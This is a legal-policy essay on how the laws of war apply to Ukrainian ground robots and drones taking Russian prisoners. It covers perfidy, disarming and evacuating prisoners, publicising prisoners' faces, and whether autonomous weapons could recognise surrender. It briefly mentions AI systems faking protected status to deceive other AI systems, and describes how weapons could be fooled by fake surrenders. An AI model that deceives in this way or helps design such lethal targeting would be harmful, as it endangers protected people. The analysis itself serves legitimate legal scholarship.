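The Ukrainians also don't have to tell the soldier that he is facing a robot. Disguising a machine as an ordinary gun position is a lawful trick, because it doesn't abuse his trust in the law.

### Perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A person commits perfidy by leading an enemy to believe that the law protects either of them from the other, intending to betray that belief. A standard example is a soldier who raises his hands so that he can shoot whoever comes to search him. Genuine surrender is not perfidy, even if the soldier hopes that guarding him will keep Ukrainian troops busy.

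Fake surrenders also endanger people who later try to surrender. According to Jasutis and colleagues, Iraqis who pretended to surrender in 2003 killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who behaved wrongly while surrendering. Sri Lanka's army chief said in 2001, during the country's civil war, that Tamil Tigers often hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking a Tiger prisoner.

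Suppose one of the three Russians had walked up to the Droid with his hands raised and thrown a grenade under its tracks. He would have deceived the operator into holding fire and then betrayed that trust, which meets the definition of perfidy. But on its wording, Article 37 doesn't forbid using perfidy to destroy an empty machine if no one is killed, injured or captured.

The requirement of human harm is easy to overlook because the definition of perfidy and the prohibition are in the same article. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026) keeps the requirement even for a battle between machines, where an AI system that fakes a protected status to deceive another AI system commits perfidy only if the deception leads to human harm. The paper also discusses whether software can trust anything. That problem doesn't arise with the January robot, because the person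 deceived would have been its operator.

The gap matters because if fake surrenders become an easy way to destroy robots, operators will stop believing real ones, just as the American soldiers in Iraq became warier. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, Corn (2023) argues for punishing attempts as well, to strengthen the deterrent. Such a rule could cover a Russian who thought there were soldiers behind the gun and meant to kill them. It might not cover one who knew the robot was alone and wanted only to wreck it, because he would not have attempted to kill anyone.

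A drone overhead could lawfully attack the man with the grenade in any case, because his attack on the robot would be a hostile act. The other two would keep their protection if they were still surrendering and had no part in the trick, although the operator might struggle to tell whether this was so.

If the man had instead lain quietly in the snow until soldiers came to search him, then set off the grenade and killed one of them, he would have committed ordinary perfidy.

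Ukrainian crews can commit perfidy too. If a crew promised safety through a loudspeaker to lure men out of a cellar and then killed them, it would have abused their trust in the same way. If the men had come out with their hands up, the crew would also have attacked men who had surrendered.

An operator who suspects a trick has less excuse for firing early than a rifleman does, because he usually risks only a machine. A frightened rifleman ten metres away may have only a second to decide whether a movement will kill him. Firing that seems reasonable in his position may not be reasonable for an operator in a shelter who can clearly see what the surrendering soldier is doing, as long as no Ukrainian soldiers are already close to that soldier.

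## Disarming, guarding and moving prisoners from a distance

A robot can make men lie down, but soldiers still have to get close to tie their hands and search under their coats. Nobody has described how this happened after the January capture, so it is best inferred from normal military practice and how other captures in Ukraine ended.

US Marines remember the steps for handling prisoners as STRESS: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard. Jasutis and colleagues, who reproduce the list, add that captors should restrain prisoners before searching them. An operator can report a capture and watch the prisoners from his shelter, and a drone pilot can lead them to the rear, but someone must restrain, search and tag them by hand.

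### Weapons and armour

Captors should tell surrendering soldiers to leave their weapons behind, approach slowly, and then lie down or stand against a wall. The men in the January footage got as far as lying down. An operator with a loudspeaker could also have them turn round, open their jackets and empty their pockets, but would still miss a grenade in a boot.

The operator couldn't reasonably make the prisoners strip, because a man lying in the snow in his shirt might not survive until a search team arrived. That winter was Ukraine's coldest since 2010, with temperatures below -20°C, according to the UN's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). The Third Geneva Convention (*Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*) also forbids captors to seriously endanger a prisoner's health by any act or omission.

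Body armour is also a problem. Under Article 18, prisoners keep their helmets, gas masks and "like articles issued for personal protection", which presumably include armoured vests. Captors may remove a vest to search under it, but they should then return it. In the January footage, at least one man took off his vest and lay down without it where a Russian drone might appear at any moment. A soldier could have checked the vest and returned it within a minute. The operator had to either let the man keep armour that might be hiding something or leave him without protection from splinters.

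### The hidden grenade

Fedoryshyn told Business Insider that a hidden grenade would destroy only metal. His point applies to the first approach to surrendering soldiers. Ukraine has reported that some Russians pretended to surrender and then attacked the soldiers who came for them.

Jasutis and colleagues report that Islamic State fighters in Mosul in 2017 pretended to surrender so that they could carry out a mass suicide attack. Iraqi troops told them to come forward in small groups, and they refused. Sending a robot to meet them would have been safer for the troops.

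A prisoner who is determined to kill Ukrainians has no reason to waste his grenade on a robot, and he can lie still until the search team arrives. The robot mainly lets that team choose a better time and place for the search. If the prisoners have lain in front of a camera for half an hour, anyone who was going to panic or change his mind has probably done so. The soldiers can then call the men forward one at a time and search each behind a wall, while the others stay well apart. This is much safer than rushing into the yard of a house the enemy has only just stopped defending, though a soldier still has to come within arm's reach of every prisoner.

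DevDroid's claim in January that there was no risk would therefore be true only if nobody searched the men, and in that case someone further back would have faced the same danger.

### Guarding with a machine gun

An armed robot makes a poor guard because its operator has almost no options between watching a prisoner and shooting him. If an unarmed prisoner struggles while soldiers are tying him up, they may use reasonable force to restrain him but must not attack him, according to Jasutis and colleagues. If he runs, they may use only the force needed to stop him. A soldier can grab his arm or knock him down, but a Droid's operator can only fire its machine gun or let him go.

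Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention treats using weapons against an escaping prisoner as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. An operator without a loudspeaker could warn him only by firing into the ground, and the other prisoners might well think that an execution had begun. Jasutis and colleagues advise against blindfolds and hoods because they may make a prisoner expect to die, and he may then start fighting or scream to his comrades not to surrender.

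The operator also needs an unbroken connection while he is the only guard. A blast or rough ground can cut even a fibre-optic cable, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

The robot is a danger to the prisoners because Russian drone crews hunt ground robots, and a warhead meant for the Droid could easily kill men lying next to it. The operator can reduce this risk by backing the robot away, which also gives him a wider view. He mustn't park it among the prisoners to discourage a Russian attack, because Article 23 forbids using prisoners to shield a place from military operations.

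The house would have been safer for the men than the yard. Jasutis and colleagues quote the Red Cross commentary on Article 19, under which prisoners are "unnecessarily exposed" if they come under enemy fire when their captors could have sheltered them. But an operator who sends unsearched men indoors can no longer see them, and they may have left their rifles inside. He could reasonably keep them outside for a few minutes while a team approaches. If the wait is several hours in severe cold, the argument for letting them back in, with the robot covering the door, is much stronger.

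### Fire on men who are surrendering

On 8 January 2026, nineteen days before DevDroid released its footage, a battalion of Ukraine's Rubizh brigade published a video of four Russians surrendering. ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* reports that a Ukrainian FPV drone found the four in a dugout, and the Ukrainians shelled it. The four came out and followed orders from a loudspeaker on a drone. While they were walking, a Russian FPV drone struck the group and killed two of them. The Ukrainians took the other two alive.

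The battalion says the Russian pilot was trying to kill men who had chosen to surrender, but ArmyInform offers no evidence of what he knew. He may have watched them leave the dugout with a Ukrainian drone above them, or he may have seen four people near Ukrainian positions and taken them for Ukrainian soldiers. Either way, the men had followed the orders from the loudspeaker, and the drone giving those orders couldn't protect them.

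In another case that month, a Russian soldier reached the Ukrainians alive. As a prisoner, he told Ukraine's 14th Mechanised Brigade that he had followed one of its Mavic drones after its pilots destroyed his position, and that Russian mortars and drones had attacked him on the way. The brigade's video also showed a second man under attack, but ArmyInform's *Russians attempted to kill their own soldiers who decided to surrender* doesn't mention whether he survived. Similarly, a Ukrainian prisoner told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in June that a Russian soldier had helped him escape attack drones, presumably Ukrainian ones, as he was surrendering. Both men were speaking in captivity and weren't free to contradict their captors.

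Two Ukrainian reports in one month show that the walk into captivity is dangerous, but not how often Russians attack surrendering Russians. Ukrainian units also have an obvious interest in publicising such attacks. A man who leaves his dugout loses his cover long before Ukrainian soldiers can protect him. A ground robot can hold him in one place, but a Russian pilot who misses him the first time then knows where to send the next drone.

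Captors kill prisoners as well. In February 2025 the UN's human rights monitors said they had received reports of 79 executions of captured Ukrainians in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. Russian forces shot many of these men on the spot after they surrendered or while holding them in custody, according to Reuters' *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers* (2025). The UN has verified 129 such killings since February 2022, at least 16 of them between mid-November 2025 and January 2026. The two totals aren't comparable, because the 129 are verified killings over more than four years and the 79 are reported killings over about five months.

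Ukrainian soldiers have also killed prisoners, though the UN has documented far fewer cases. UN News (2025) reported in December that investigators had recorded four executions of Russian prisoners by Ukrainian forces and were reviewing credible allegations about three more incidents.

Few of these killings reach a court. By July 2026 Ukraine had convicted only five Russian soldiers, two of them in their absence, and investigators often couldn't get to the places where the killings happened (Euronews (2026)). A complete recording from a robot or drone could help by showing that a man was alive and unarmed at a certain time, and perhaps who took charge of him. A short clip that ends with him on the ground is much less useful to a prosecutor.

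### The wounded man

If the blood on one of the January prisoners was his own, Ukraine owed him medical care from the moment he fell into its power. Article 15 requires the captor to provide this care free of charge. The First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers on land, also requires each side to search for and collect the wounded of both armies and take them somewhere safer for treatment, according to a paper on wartime evacuations from Chatham House, a London research institute.

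Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte asked in Articles of War in 2023 whether Ukraine would have to send medics to the wounded, or drop shelter and supplies to prisoners who couldn't move, if the only captor present were a drone. They admitted that such questions might seem academic, given how Ukraine was using its drones at the time.

Questions about handling prisoners from a distance seem much less theoretical now. *Robot rescue*, in the British Army's Soldier magazine, describes a Ukrainian with a shattered foot who was stranded about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines for a month while drones brought him food and water. Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion then sent a Maul, an evacuation robot it had developed with DevDroid, on a six-hour mission to fetch him. A mine blew off one of the robot's wheels halfway there, but the operator could still control it.

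A unit that can do this for its own soldier can't plausibly say that a wounded Russian is beyond help because no medic is nearby. A drone can drop a tourniquet and dressings, and the other prisoners can put them on. The operator has to let them move, even though he can't easily tell on a screen whether a man reaching into a bag wants a bandage or a pistol. If the wounded man can't walk, the unit should consider sending an evacuation robot, as it would for a Ukrainian.

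The law doesn't require the impossible, so a Russian prisoner may have to wait days for a robot, as Ukrainian casualties sometimes do, if the danger is the same. But under the First Convention, only medical urgency may decide who gets treatment first. A crew with one available Maul couldn't send it to a lightly wounded Ukrainian and leave a Russian to bleed to death.

### Walking or riding to the rear

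Article 19 requires captors to evacuate prisoners from the combat zone "as soon as possible". Captors may delay briefly if the route is too dangerous, but Brian Jones, an American military law professor, warns in Articles of War that prisoners become harder to feed, shelter and protect properly the longer they stay near the fighting. A wounded or sick prisoner may stay behind for a time if moving him would be riskier than leaving him.

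Most prisoners walk, as the men captured in Kharkiv region did behind a flying drone. The Droid could also escort men on foot, since its top speed was a little above walking pace, but its operator would have to watch the prisoners and the ground ahead at the same time. A flying drone can pass over ditches. With either machine, the crew has to radio neighbouring units so that their pilots don't attack the group.

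Large groups of prisoners need human guards. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps published a video of dozens of Russian prisoners walking through a forest in single file, after an operation in which it had used ground robots behind Russian lines. Ukrainian soldiers guarded the column closely, then packed the men together and held an improvised roll call, according to Kottasová and Vlasova. CNN couldn't verify the video, but the corps had good reason not to leave the guarding to robots, since one operator can't keep his gun on dozens of men strung out among trees.

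The other option is to have the robot carry the prisoner. The security service's Alpha special operations centre did this with a TW 12.7, Ukrainska Pravda reported on 5 January 2026. The robot collected the man from Ukrainian positions and took him to other members of the service. The account came from DevDroid, which gave no date, distance or place and didn't say whether the man was wounded or had been tied to the robot.

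The soldiers who captured him had presumably searched him already, and others were waiting at the far end. No soldiers accompanied him on the journey between them. This was a sensible use of a robot, because two guards walking him to the rear would have had to cross the same ground twice. It was also quite different from what DevDroid suggested three weeks later.

Article 20 requires captors to evacuate prisoners humanely and in conditions similar to those in which they move their own troops. Ukraine moves its own wounded by robot, so putting a Russian prisoner on one isn't unlawful in itself. But Ukrainian casualties often travel inside a steel capsule, while the TW 12.7 is built to carry a heavy machine gun. A prisoner riding on the outside of it would have no such protection, on a vehicle that Russian drone pilots particularly want to destroy. Ukrainska Pravda doesn't describe how the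 prisoner travelled. If he rode in the open when a capsule was available, Ukraine would find that choice hard to defend under Article 20.

A Droid TW-7.62 could not have carried all three of the January prisoners. Its platform carries about 300 kilograms, including the turret, gun and ammunition. Three 80-kilogram men would take up 240 kilograms of that, and they would also need room to sit. The robot could carry one badly wounded man if the other two could lift him on.

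### If nobody can fetch them

Sometimes there is no safe way to move prisoners. If they were captured in "unusual conditions of combat" that prevent their evacuation, Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I requires their captors to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

Jasutis and colleagues consider a difficult case in which a platoon has taken 60 prisoners and sent them to a building 500 metres away with four guards. Fighting breaks out, and the commander calls the guards back. The guards can't bring the prisoners to the trenches without endangering them, and they can't harm them just because nobody is left to watch them. They have to leave the prisoners in the building, even though the men may rejoin the enemy.

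The operator of a single robot also has to let the men go if no soldiers can come and the men can't safely walk out, even though this leaves fewer prisoners for the exchange fund. He could back the robot away and ask other crews to hold their fire while the men left. A drone could drop water and dressings and perhaps show them the least exposed route. He couldn't keep them lying in the yard until the following night, hoping a team would get through, because Article 23 forbids holding prisoners where they may come under fire.

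Keeping the prisoners safe is especially hard here because Russian troops may fire on men they saw surrender. If the prisoners fear their own side more than the walk to Ukrainian lines, the crew should probably let them try it and guide them as well as it can. That would at least respect the choice the men made when they came out to surrender.

A Ukrainian unit probably could not rely on Article 41(3) very often. Its drafters were thinking of cases such as a small long-range patrol deep in enemy territory that can't bring prisoners home. An army that sends robots on thousands of missions a month into ground too dangerous for its infantry can hardly call those conditions unusual. The better reading is that a commander who sends an armed robot to a house full of Russians should expect some of them to surrender, and should decide beforehand who will collect them. Jones similarly argues that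 armies should plan transport and guards for mass surrenders in advance.

A crew that does its best and still fails has not necessarily committed a crime. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte write that a negligent failure to meet these duties would not be a grave breach, the Convention's most serious kind of violation, though they still expect Ukraine to make its best efforts.

### The handover

Article 20 requires the captors to make a list, as soon as possible, of the prisoners being evacuated. A prisoner must give his name, rank, date of birth and service number if asked, and his captors may not use any form of coercion to get more information. An operator with a loudspeaker and microphone could collect names, but the soldiers who take over at the end of the journey would have to check identity documents.

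Under Article 12, prisoners are in the hands of the enemy state, not of the unit that captured them. Ukraine is therefore responsible for their treatment whether the operator, the search team or the security service is controlling them.

Many Russians report abuse at this stage. UN News writes that more than half of the 137 prisoners held by Ukraine whom UN monitors interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment during interrogation or transfer, before they reached an official camp. In the UN's later report, covering December 2025 to May 2026, about half of the Russian prisoners interviewed described such treatment early in their captivity. Nearly all the released Ukrainians interviewed described such treatment in Russian captivity, though several said that conditions had gradually improved since late 2024.

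These interviews show why a video of a calm surrender is weak evidence of good treatment. A robot can spare a prisoner the frightening moment when a nervous soldier might shoot him, but the danger of abuse begins after people take over. The interviews don't show what happened to the three men in the January footage.

### Publishing the prisoners' faces

Article 13 requires captors to protect prisoners of war against insults and "public curiosity". The drafters in 1949 were probably thinking of prisoners marched through jeering crowds. Mahnad (2022), in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity*, explains how the International Committee of the Red Cross now applies the rule to photographs and video. Any image that lets viewers identify a prisoner presumably exposes him to public curiosity, so nobody should publish even a respectful one without a compelling reason. His consent makes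 no difference, because he can't freely refuse captors who control his safety, and the Convention doesn't let prisoners give up their rights.

The UK government's *'Public curiosity' in the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2007), written with the British Red Cross, takes much the same position. It allows exceptions, such as for a senior officer or a fugitive from international justice. It also sometimes allows pictures of prisoners in undignified circumstances if they expose a serious violation, but the publisher must hide the prisoners' identities. As far as anyone knows, none of these exceptions applies to the three ordinary soldiers lying in the snow.

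No published description of the January footage mentions blurring, and Olumba's remark about the men's expressions suggests that viewers could see their faces. The men were presumably in Ukrainian custody by the time DevDroid released the footage, so Article 13 protected them by then, whatever their status when the robot filmed them.

DevDroid is a private company, and the American television station 10TV concluded, after consulting a law professor, that the Geneva Conventions don't bind private persons who share such images. But Ukraine has a duty to protect its prisoners from public curiosity, and a military unit that gives a manufacturer unblurred footage to publish does little to fulfil that duty. The news organisations that repeated the video also had to decide whether to show it. Mahnad advises them not to assume that pictures are lawful because a government supplied them.

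There are serious arguments for publishing footage of prisoners. A family may learn that a missing man is alive. Captors may be less likely to kill or hide a prisoner whom thousands of people have seen, which matters because UN investigators keep finding executions and abuse early in captivity. Footage can also help prosecutors, and a Russian soldier who sees that others survived surrendering to a robot may be more willing to do the same.

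Mahnad accepts several of these points but thinks the Convention already provides for them. Captors pass prisoners' details to their government and families through the Red Cross, prisoners can write home on "capture cards", and Red Cross delegates have a right to visit the camps. This argument is less convincing if a captor ignores these arrangements. Even then, showing a prisoner's face is rarely essential. A blurred video shows Russian soldiers just as well that surrender is possible, and investigators can keep the original.

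Publicity can harm a prisoner long after it ends. Mahnad writes that surrender alone may provoke violence against a man or his family after his release, apart from any prosecution in Russia. The only strong reason to show the January prisoners' faces would be doubt about whether they were still alive, and even then a private message to their families through the Red Cross would be better.

Ukrainian units often publish more than a prisoner's face. The 14th Brigade's post about the man who escaped the mortars included his first name and mocked his reasons for joining the war as a "classic set of excuses". Article 13 protects prisoners from insults as well as public curiosity, and neither the name nor the mockery was needed to show that Russians had fired on him. RIA Novosti likewise published the full name of the Ukrainian prisoner it reported on.

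## Whether a weapon could recognise surrender without an operator

As far as anyone knows, a person watching a screen decided not to shoot the three men in the January footage. An autonomous weapon would have to detect the surrender itself, or its users would have to send it only where nobody could surrender to it. The Droid can already find people and keep its gun trained on them, but software that only finds people can't distinguish a man with his hands up from a man with a rifle.

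### Sparrow's argument

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns whether a machine can tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow (2015), an Australian philosopher, assumed in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that it could, at least in some kinds of fighting, and asked what would happen when the soldiers gave up. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't recognise surrender, since people can, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

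One reason was poor computer vision. In 2015 even the best systems couldn't reliably recognise objects from a moving vehicle in changing light, and a weapon would also have to recognise actions such as a soldier leaving cover or dropping his rifle. This part of the argument is weaker now. The Droid's software detects people hundreds of metres away, and widely available AI models can describe what people in a picture are doing. Fog and smoke are still a problem for both software and human operators.

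Sparrow's point about intention has held up better. A list of gestures isn't enough to identify surrender, because the signs vary between countries and kinds of unit, and two armies may not share them. On Sparrow's account, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends to make this so clear that the enemy could not reasonably miss it. A sincere signal of this kind changes the soldier's status at once, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A weapon would have to infer these intentions from his behaviour. Sparrow argues that people do this well because evolution has made primates very good at reading each other's minds.

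The weapon would also have to handle false surrenders. If soldiers learn that it does not fire on anyone with raised hands, they can raise their hands whenever it appears and resume fighting once it has gone. Software could probably detect the trick if they opened fire immediately. But if the same men raised their hands again, it would have to determine whether they were still pretending. Without a video link, people on the weapon's own side might never learn of the deception.

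In a footnote, Sparrow describes soldiers who sincerely surrender to a machine that can't take prisoners, but no troops come to collect them. After a reasonable time, he thinks, they may take up arms again. Their enemies might then start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be "disastrous". A remotely operated robot can cause the same problem if no troops follow it.

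### Replies and workarounds

People miss surrenders as well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin would judge machines against how soldiers actually perform in the field. By that standard, a weapon that missed fewer surrenders than infantry would save lives. Sparrow also considers two stricter standards. One is the performance of a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check, and the other is near perfection, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all. He doesn't choose between them. Reasonable effort seems closest to the wording of Article 41.

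The simplest workaround is to require a person's approval before the weapon fires. Sparrow objects that this gives up the main advantages of autonomy, which are working without a radio link and reacting faster than a human. A weapon that always needs approval isn't autonomous. If it needs approval only in doubtful cases, it will still kill a surrendering man whom its software has classified as a fighter with high confidence.

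Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, draws the opposite conclusion from the problem of speed. A machine can identify a target and fire within milliseconds, while a person may need seconds to judge whether someone is surrendering. Nardacci argues that the machine may therefore have to make the check itself, holding fire and referring unclear cases to a person when there is time. He founded the Human Flag Association, a small Swiss advocacy group. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's paper on autonomous weapons among the documents of its 2026 expert meetings. His argument is strongest for an FPV drone in its final dive. A ground robot can usually wait for a person to decide, so its designers have less justification for leaving the person out.

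Designers could also limit what the weapon attacks. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed programming autonomous weapons to attack only other machines, troops who were firing at the time, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. Soldiers who are firing have plainly not surrendered, but they would soon learn to stop when the weapon came near, and Sparrow sees nothing unethical in that. Attacking a soldier's weapon may also kill the soldier.

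Sparrow thinks the best option is to use such weapons only where surrender is easy to see or rare. A surrendering tank crew typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and climbs out on top. Ships signal surrender with flags and lights. Aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in towns or jungle, and most of the fighting near Lyman is between small groups of men on foot, among houses and trees.

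### A signal for machines

Soldiers could instead carry a device that machines can easily recognise, so that a weapon wouldn't need to interpret their posture. Sparrow considers a "surrender beacon", a transmitter that sends an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Once a soldier switched it on, any autonomous weapon in range would have to spare him.

A surrender beacon could work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Sparrow finds it harder to imagine every infantryman carrying one, let alone every insurgent. The beacon would also have to be the only way to surrender to a machine, because otherwise the weapon would still need to recognise raised hands and white flags. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, then couldn't surrender to it. Sparrow leaves open whether armies could accept this. It might deny the soldier quarter, meaning the chance to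 be taken alive. Or it might be enough for the weapon to recognise an agreed signal, since no rule can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

Both armies in Ukraine are regular forces and could in theory issue beacons. But Russia treats voluntary surrender as a crime, so its commanders seem unlikely to issue them. Both sides also jam radio signals, and a transmitter would reveal to a soldier's own side where he was and that he was surrendering. A beacon would not prevent fake surrenders either, since a soldier can switch it on without meaning to surrender.

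A visual sign avoids some of these difficulties. Developers could train software to look for the gesture in the "I Want to Live" instructions. A gesture costs nothing and can't be jammed. But Article 41 also protects a soldier who surrenders clearly without knowing the gesture, so it could only be an additional way to surrender.

### The January surrender without an operator

If an autonomous version of the Droid had been in the yard, it would first have had to detect the men. The Droid's software can already do this in reasonable weather.

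Next, the weapon would have had to read the men's posture. Software can estimate the positions of a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in an image, and three men walking out with their hands up would be among the easiest cases. But they ended up lying in the snow, and soldiers also lie down to take cover or aim. If the weapon had first seen them then, their posture alone would have been little evidence of surrender.

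The robot would then have had to check for weapons. Finding a rifle is easier than establishing that a man doesn't have one. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a body within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. A man who dropped his rifle and walked away would no longer fit that description, but the law can also protect men who would still fit it, such as one who lay down beside his rifle, or one who was caught by surprise and raised his arms with the rifle still slung over his shoulder.

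The weapon would also have had to judge what the men intended. Software could have read the cardboard sign in Kharkiv region, but the Ukrainian crew still feared a trap after reading it. The crew waited to see what the men did next, and an autonomous ground robot could do the same. Waiting is probably the best way to judge intent, as long as the robot's users are prepared to lose the robot. Waiting wouldn't help a badly wounded man who can't signal, so the weapon would have to recognise his wounds.

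Finally, the software would have had to keep track of which men had surrendered, even though they came out one after another and someone walking in front of the camera could have briefly hidden one of them. It would have had to keep treating each man as protected unless he attacked or tried to escape. It would also have had to signal the surrender to other weapons, because an FPV drone arriving a minute later would have detected only three soldiers lying in the snow.

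### What the error rates would mean

Nardacci recommends testing surrender recognition against set benchmarks before a weapon enters service, but gives no measured error rates for any system. A rate measured on clear summer footage would be of little use for predicting errors on a foggy December morning.

The numbers in the following example are therefore invented. Suppose an autonomous weapon meets 100 soldiers, one at a time. It fails to recognise 10% of genuine surrenders, and it wrongly classifies 5% of ordinary fighters as surrendering. It attacks everyone it does not classify as surrendering. The result depends heavily on how many soldiers want to surrender and how many pretend to. The last row assumes that the weapon classifies everyone who pretends as surrendering.

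| Of 100 soldiers | Surrendering men attacked | Fighters spared | Share of those spared who had really surrendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 surrender, 80 fight | 2 | 4 | 82% |
| 2 surrender, 98 fight | 0.2 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 20 surrender, 40 fight, 40 pretend | 2 | 42 | 30% |

In the first row, the weapon kills or wounds two men whom the law protects and lets four fighters go. A human operator might do better or worse, but comparing the two requires knowing how often operators miss a surrender.

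The second row is probably closer to ordinary fighting, because few soldiers surrender on any given day. In that row, the weapon attacks a surrendering man only once in 500 encounters, but nearly three-quarters of the men it spares are still fighting. A unit that kept meeting those men again would want a stricter test for surrender. If its engineers cut false alarms to 1% and missed surrenders rose to 50% as a result, the weapon would spare only about one fighter in 100 encounters, but it would attack one of the two men who surrendered. Nardacci argues that anyone who makes such a trade should have to record the reasons. This seems the least an army could do, since otherwise a software setting that no commander approved could determine who lives.

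In the third row, soldiers have learned to exploit the weapon, so it does not fire on 42 men who are still fighting, even though its software is no worse than before.

Even a 10% miss rate would be hard to achieve. If recognition takes five steps, as in the yard, and a failure at any one of them means a missed surrender, each step has to succeed about 98% of the time. At 95% per step, the weapon would miss nearly a quarter of surrenders. (This assumes that the failures are independent. In practice fog would affect several steps at once.)

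### What the law would require

Ukraine may already have used a weapon that raises these questions. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told a press event in London that in mid-2024 Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut, where onboard AI was to find and attack targets within a set zone. The drones had no video feed or data link. *New Scientist* published his account on 10 June 2026, and nobody has confirmed it. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting performance data, but still analyses the case as if the report were true.

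Anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful. If the operators knew that there were no civilians in the zone, the drones didn't need to tell civilians from soldiers. But the operators couldn't rule out surrendering or wounded soldiers in advance, because nobody had chosen the individual targets yet. Sari concludes that the attack broke the law unless the drones themselves could check whether a target was surrendering or wounded.

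He also asks whether using such drones amounts to denying quarter. Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and it also forbids conducting hostilities on that basis. If sending out a weapon that can't recognise surrender counts as conducting hostilities on that basis, its users break the law even if no one tries to surrender.

One objection is that artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and nobody thinks gunners deny quarter by firing them. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which can take up to forty minutes to reach its target. If the ship surrenders after the launch, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime. He describes a weapon used this way as being on a "tight leash", meaning that it strikes soon after a person has checked the particular targets.

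A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for days or months and attack people whom nobody has checked. Its users know when they launch it that some of those people may try to surrender and fail, though they may sincerely wish the software were better. Sparrow thinks that whether these users have denied quarter depends on what the rule demands, which he admits he can't settle. If it forbids only deliberately denying every chance to surrender, they may not have broken it. This reading is supported by the fact that attackers don't have to offer a chance to surrender. If the rule requires attackers to keep surrender possible, the users have broken it.

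The narrow reading seems reasonable for a short attack on men whom someone has just seen fighting. It is much harder to defend if an army fills a strip of land with weapons that attack every soldier they find in it, because the commander has then knowingly created a zone where nobody can surrender, whatever he wishes.

Mines are the closest existing comparison, since they also attack long after anyone has checked the target. The comparison is largely inconclusive, as Sparrow says. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, but anti-tank mines remain lawful even though they can't recognise surrender either.

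Responsibility may also fall on people far from the front. Nardacci suggests that a commander who approves a weapon without surrender recognition might have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent a crime, if such recognition was technically achievable and the danger was foreseeable. He says that current law doesn't require any particular design.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a final report by consensus after three years of work. The report contains elements for a future agreement but does not specify whether that agreement should be binding.

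EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, examines the report's definition. The definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. The word "capable" could bring DevDroid's turrets within the definition even while a person fires every shot, because their automatic firing is, by an employee's account, only switched off. Lundgren and Wood, in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), consider the definition far too broad. They argue that it could include a weapon meant only to hit equipment, because falling debris can kill people.

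An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts of the weapon to be "functionally integrated". The final wording requires only that they operate together, which Sari thinks could cover loose networks of sensors and weapons. This might help surrendering soldiers. If a flying drone films a man's raised hands but the information never reaches the robot that shoots him, the fault is in the network, and a rule that covered only the gun would not apply to it.

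The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the final report to delegates the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires human judgement and control, includes measures on risk and responsibility, and affirms that the law of war applies. He did not mention soldiers *hors de combat*, but affirming the existing law at least leaves their protection intact.

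The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) criticised the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for not banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

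This would remove most of the recognition problem, although a tank's crew can surrender too. The final report is unlikely to include the ban. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements set no new legal standards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was sufficient to start negotiating a treaty. The ICRC had said the same of the draft.

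States had to decide on those negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a large majority favoured binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a treaty.

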